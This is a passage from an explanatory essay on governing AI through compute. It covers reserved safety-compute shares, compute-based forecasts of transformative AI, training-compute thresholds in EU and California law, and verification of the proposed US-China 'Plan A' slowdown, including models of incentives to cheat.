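The AI Futures Project's proposal tries to avoid having to decide what counts as safety research by requiring companies to publish what they do with safety compute, including code and results. A company that did capability research on those chips would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. The objection to Finke's count, that companies rarely publish the work that improves their best models, supports this idea. If the objection is right, forced publication would remove most of the reason to disguise that work as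 safety research.

A publication requirement might also lead safety researchers to avoid experiments on a company's newest models and methods, because the code would leak, and work on older systems could be less relevant to the danger. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some details, such as code that reveals a model's design, with auditors ruling on further requests. Companies could use each exception to hide capability work, so the auditors would again have to make the judgment that publication was meant to replace. Alternatively, the group suggests that auditors estimate how much a company would gain from any capability insights in its safety research, and adjust the required share to match.

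Even honest safety research can advance capability. A better way to make models follow instructions, for example, can make them safer and more useful. In one version of Gan's model, a chip used for safety speeds up capability a fifth as much as a chip used for capability research, the same ratio that the AI Futures Project assumes. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.5% then makes capability research about 2% faster and ends takeoff roughly six days early. The risk under the constant plan is 58.7%, barely higher than the 58.1% without spillover.

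Spillover still matters to the planner. If safety research brings better models sooner, customers lose less, and a regulator who knew this could allocate more compute to safety within the same service budget. In Gan's test, a regulator who had to choose a constant plan without knowing how safety research works was at most 0.15 percentage points worse off in the ten cases without spillover, but as much as 5.9 points worse off in the cases with it. Learning in advance whether spillover was present eliminated that worst-case loss, while learning whether safety research was weak did not reduce it at all.

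These results cover only one rate of spillover from safety research to capabilities, and they assume the regulator sees how much compute goes to each use. If spillover were stronger, safety research would be harder to distinguish from capability research, and the rule would slow frontier progress less. Testing the idea would require measuring how much later models gain from safety findings, which records of chip-hours don't show.

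No American rule yet requires any of this. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, with internal teams, independent auditors and a board committee to check the controls. As Gan points out, the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research or specify whether that compute should come from capability research or customers. A company could therefore comply while giving safety research any share of its compute.

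## Forecasting and regulating AI by counting compute

Forecasters and lawmakers need to know only how much computing a developer has done or could do. A plan that reserves a share of compute for safety also requires knowing whether a chip is working on safety or on capability. Forecasting and regulation therefore rely on the easier part of premise 5, that people can see compute and count it.

### From compute to dates

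For several years, the standard method for using compute to forecast when transformative AI would arrive came from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, then projected when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

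Cotra based several of her estimates on biology, which is why people call the report *Biological Anchors*. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years, and this was the starting point for her lowest estimate. Her highest was about 10⁴¹ FLOP, the computation performed by all nervous systems over the history of animal evolution. She assigned probabilities to six estimates and arrived at a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she revised the median to about 2040.

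A simplified calculation with round numbers close to hers shows where the dates come from. Suppose transformative AI takes 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the largest training run of 2025 is equivalent to 10²⁷. The gap is a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings. If spending on the largest run doubles every two years, and compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every two and a half years, effective compute doubles 1.3 times a year and closes the gap in 18 years.

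| Assumption | Doublings per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years | 1.3 | 2043 |
| Same, but spending stops growing in 2030 | 1.3, then 0.8 | 2051 |
| Algorithms triple in efficiency every year | 2.5 | 2034 |
| Same, but spending stops growing in 2030 | 2.5, then 2.0 | 2035 |

An end to spending growth delays the date by eight years if algorithms improve slowly, but by only about one year if they improve at the threefold rate that researchers later measured. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when chips become scarcer, which is doubtful if research needs chips for experiments.

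The required compute matters even more, and nobody can check it in advance. Each extra factor of ten makes the date in the top row two and a half years later, and Cotra's biological figures span 17 factors of ten.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report, also for Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop. As AI systems take over tasks, they help design chips and improve algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and AI can take over more tasks. Davidson mainly wanted to estimate the length of takeoff, which he defined as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He thought there was about a 50% chance that this would take less than three years.

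The AI Futures Project's model, first published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, extrapolates METR's time horizons as a function of effective compute instead of starting from the brain. It uses the result to estimate when a system will first fully automate coding, then simulates how AI coders, experimental compute and research judgment together speed up algorithmic progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that his median date for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. He finds METR's trend and the growth of AI revenue the most compelling evidence, although METR's tests have become too easy to show clearly whether the trend is still accelerating.

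All of these methods depend on how fast the leading developers' compute grows, and that growth may slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock had tripled in 2025. A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's only until the developer has most of the supply. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and keep growing a third faster than the total, they reach about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level that may already be near $1 trillion. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop, because even flat spending would add to the stock of chips for years.

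Suppose a developer's compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, while algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year instead of twelvefold. In Davidson's framework, if doing all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times the effective compute of doing 20% of them, takeoff lasts 5.1 years instead of 3.7, before counting any feedback. In the AI Futures Project's approach, time horizons that had been doubling every four months would double about every five and a half. Going from tasks that take two working days to tasks that take a working year would then take 39 months instead of 28.

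These delays are probably underestimates, because a developer with fewer chips would also run fewer experiments. But once AI can do most of the research, a slowdown in chips matters less if AI labour can replace experiments. The forecast therefore depends on the same elasticity of substitution that economists have not been able to estimate reliably.

### Why governments can count compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give four reasons why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. It is detectable, because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse someone a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can share it. It is quantifiable. Finally, a few companies dominate key steps of its supply chain, such as chip design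 and the lithography machines that print the smallest circuits.

Governments could use these properties to see who is building powerful AI, steer compute towards beneficial uses and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss a dozen possible mechanisms, including an international registry of chips, compulsory reports from cloud providers and limits on how many chips can be networked together. They disagree among themselves about which are desirable. They also warn that such rules could threaten privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power, so they would exempt small-scale computing.

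The claim that compute is detectable has held up well. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track the largest sites without the owners' help.

Counting compute is difficult, as Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's share shows. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converted into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of some 20 million H100s by then, but installation takes time. If it takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and OpenAI had 14%. Part of the uncertainty about OpenAI's share therefore comes from the world total, and inspectors could reduce it by visiting data centres.

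Outsiders cannot easily see what companies use their AI chips for. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, yet Epoch AI could not tell whether Google DeepMind had more than OpenAI. Google also uses its chips to serve cloud customers and rank content, and Meta uses many of its own to choose what people see on Instagram.

Keeping compute from people also takes more than refusing to ship them chips, because they can rent it without any hardware moving. Anthropic, for example, rented a whole data centre from Musk's company, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. A regulator who tracks only sales would miss this, which is a reason to collect reports from cloud providers too.

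Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most compute, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta, together used probably less than half of the world's total. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and fields such as biology and robotics. A rule that covers only the five would therefore leave out most AI compute. If 1 per cent of the 16 million operating chips, or 160,000, ran at a third of their peak speed for 100 days, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above every threshold now in force.

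### Thresholds in law

Two laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Both laws count fine-tuning and other later training as well as the main run.

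| Rule | Who is covered | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission; test the model, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model against theft |
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents to the state; protect whistleblowers |
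| SB 53, large developers | The same, with annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of risk assessments for models used internally |

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. Suppose a developer needs 10²⁶ FLOP today to reach some dangerous capability. The next table shows how much compute the same capability would take later if efficiency grows threefold or sixfold a year, the two estimates discussed earlier. It also shows what the chips would cost at $2.95 an hour if they ran at full speed.

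| Years later | Compute at 3× a year | Chip rent | Compute at 6× a year | Chip rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $82 million | 10²⁶ FLOP | $82 million |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | $27 million | 2 × 10²⁵ | $14 million |
| 2 | 1 × 10²⁵ | $9 million | 3 × 10²⁴ | $2 million |
| 3 | 4 × 10²⁴ | $3 million | 5 × 10²³ | $400,000 |

The actual cost would be several times higher, since chips never run at full speed and developers also pay for staff and failed experiments. Even so, the capability falls below California's threshold almost at once, and below the European threshold after about two years at the slower rate or 15 months at the faster one.

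The threshold also becomes too low as training runs grow. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is among the largest today, will be 1/64 the size of the largest in three years. The law would then cover many models far behind the leading ones.

Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold depends on the danger. If the worry is a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall about as fast as training efficiency rises, and it will soon cover ordinary companies and universities. If the worry is abilities that no earlier model has had, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, so a single threshold can't address both worries.

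### The case against thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these rules in a 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to identify dangerous models. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outscored the 180-billion-parameter Falcon with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

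Hooker prefers thresholds that move with the models developers are currently building, combined with other measures of risk. A moving threshold avoids covering too many outdated models, but it is more likely to miss dangerous ones. If a dangerous ability comes to require little compute, a model could have it without ever reaching the rising threshold.

Compute thresholds can also miss dangerous narrow models. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised system, such as one for military or biological applications, could be dangerous after very little training compute. The American executive order of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

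Counts of training compute also leave out the compute a model uses when it answers. A law that ranked OpenAI's models by training compute would probably have put GPT-4.5 ahead of the stronger GPT-5. Regulators could count run-time compute as well, but the same model may use a thousand times as much for one customer as for another, so the developer can't report a single figure when it releases the model.

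Ideas can spread without chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country whose AI is six months behind the leader's. The AI Futures Project judges that such a country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. For the model to match that judgment, 81% of the country's initial progress has to come from the leader's ideas and 19% from its own research. That share follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it. If it is roughly right, keeping algorithms secret could matter more than restricting chips. In the model, halving the rate at which ideas spread lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it by 1.3 months. The model doesn't include the cost of either policy.

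Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold only selects which developers to examine, as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in a 2024 paper on training compute thresholds. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and regulators can measure it before anyone uses the model. Training compute is a poor measure of danger, but tests and risk assessments can measure danger afterwards.

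Using compute thresholds as a filter is a good answer to the complaint that they catch harmless models, since the developer of a harmless model faces only some delay and paperwork. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, because nobody examines a model that the filter lets through. The European law partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk and to change the threshold without new legislation. In California, a state agency can recommend a new definition each year, but the legislature has to adopt it.

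### Plan A

A more ambitious use of compute counting is to support an international treaty. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended Plan A, a "verified slowdown" (Axios, *First look*, 2026) in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

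Plan A assumes that neither country trusts the other, so each must be able to see where the other's chips are. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how this would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. They would find existing chips by looking for giant data centres, which are identifiable by their size and power use, and would trace the rest through sales records. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would then move its chips into licensed data centres that the other could inspect.

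Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this with the long-standing regulation of foods such as eggs and milk.

The authors expect this kind of control to be temporary, for three reasons that Astral Codex Ten explains. First, treaties break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lost Russia's participation in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Second, a country could hide the remaining 1.5% of its chips and use them to build a dangerous military AI, which they think would take somewhat more than a decade. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous system, inspectors can't find every place where someone might be doing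 it.

The missing 1.5% is still a large number of chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11%, measured by power. Applied to 16 million operating chips, that is about 1.8 million, and 1.5% of them is about 26,000. At full speed, they would pass California's threshold in around six weeks. The figure of more than a decade is for something much harder, an intelligence explosion that gives the hidden project a decisive advantage. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

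Plan A's defence against cheating is weakest if a much more efficient algorithm appears. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers would probably discover and publish one that runs on modest hardware, and that governments should therefore restrict the sharing of AI research. Others replied that the plan includes significant measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting publication would leave the American and Chinese governments with an efficient algorithm that either could run in secret. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes another reply, which is that sudden improvements have rarely worked far below the largest scale. If so, the historical record supports Plan A, although compute was growing quickly throughout that period.

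Another proposal in the same discussion is to restrict the chip supply heavily and let algorithms improve, which its proponent thought could gain 15 to 30 years. Plan A does nearly the reverse. It lets compute grow and tries to hold back algorithms, partly because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre.

Critics also doubt that governments would agree to the plan. Semafor compared it to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. The plan's own estimate of the chance that something like it happens is 5–20%. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all compute use, but has no procedures for deciding what to do with that information.

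### How inspectors could check

Governments could start with simple methods, such as sending inspectors to data centres to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this possible immediately if countries grant access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also covers methods that need little or no cooperation, which matter most for finding undeclared data centres.

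Finding out what the chips are doing takes new equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices that tap the network inside a data centre and record what passes between the machines. The operator commits to the records so that it can't change them later. Inspectors then pick some at random and rerun those computations in an isolated room to see whether the results match. If 1% of the recorded work breaks the rules, checking 500 random samples has a 99% chance of finding at least one violation, almost regardless of how many records there are. Inspectors therefore have little to rerun, but the method works only for chips they know about.

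*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that countries account for all their large-scale compute, so that inspectors can look for any that isn't being used for permitted activities. It suggests six largely independent layers of evidence, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblowers, so that a country would have to defeat several at once to cheat. Many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to break them.

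Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, estimates that checking AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. 80,000 Hours puts Plan A's initial hardware cost at single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. The Institute for Progress has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now.

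### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Even perfect chip counts would not make a pause stable, because the chips keep accumulating. Gan models two countries that pause their capability research while continuing safety research. The follower is six months behind, and if it secretly restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After a year, the gap in capability is the same, but the follower has four times as many chips and needs only 8.6 months. After two years, it needs 5.7 months. The leader must discover the breach and respond within that time.

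Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2p

which equals the value of cooperating when p is about 32%. Monitoring has to reach that chance within the time available, so it must become more intensive as the time shrinks. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing and won't pay more than that for monitoring.

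| Months into the pause | Months the leader has to respond | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, and cooperation stops being worthwhile. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, no agreement is possible. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 10.9. If both countries commit to matching each other's safety research, with inspections to verify it, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 25.5 because it carries less risk and is worth more.

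More evenly matched countries have less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, then on the first day it would be 4.4 months from catching up, which is too soon for an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

These dates are illustrative because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But in the same calculations, a leader overtaken during a 36-month pause still finishes first after it restarts, so a breakout matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. A 32% chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

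Plan A's pause lasts five years, far longer than any of these limits. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the deal collapsed, countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they had when the deal began. Plan A would therefore make new data centres easy to destroy. The United States and China could each hold a kill switch for the other's new chips, or they could build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

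Chip tracking would also slow a secret project. Gan's calculations assume the cheating country uses its full research programme, but under Plan A it would have only the chips it had hidden. If it had 1.5% of its usual research compute, its own research would run at about 12% of normal speed, because research speed in the model grows with the square root of compute. Gan's simplest formula, which ignores growth in compute and improvements in the models, gives a catch-up time of about 34 months instead of 16. This assumes the hidden project still receives the leader's ideas at the usual rate, and Plan A would have the leader publish its research.
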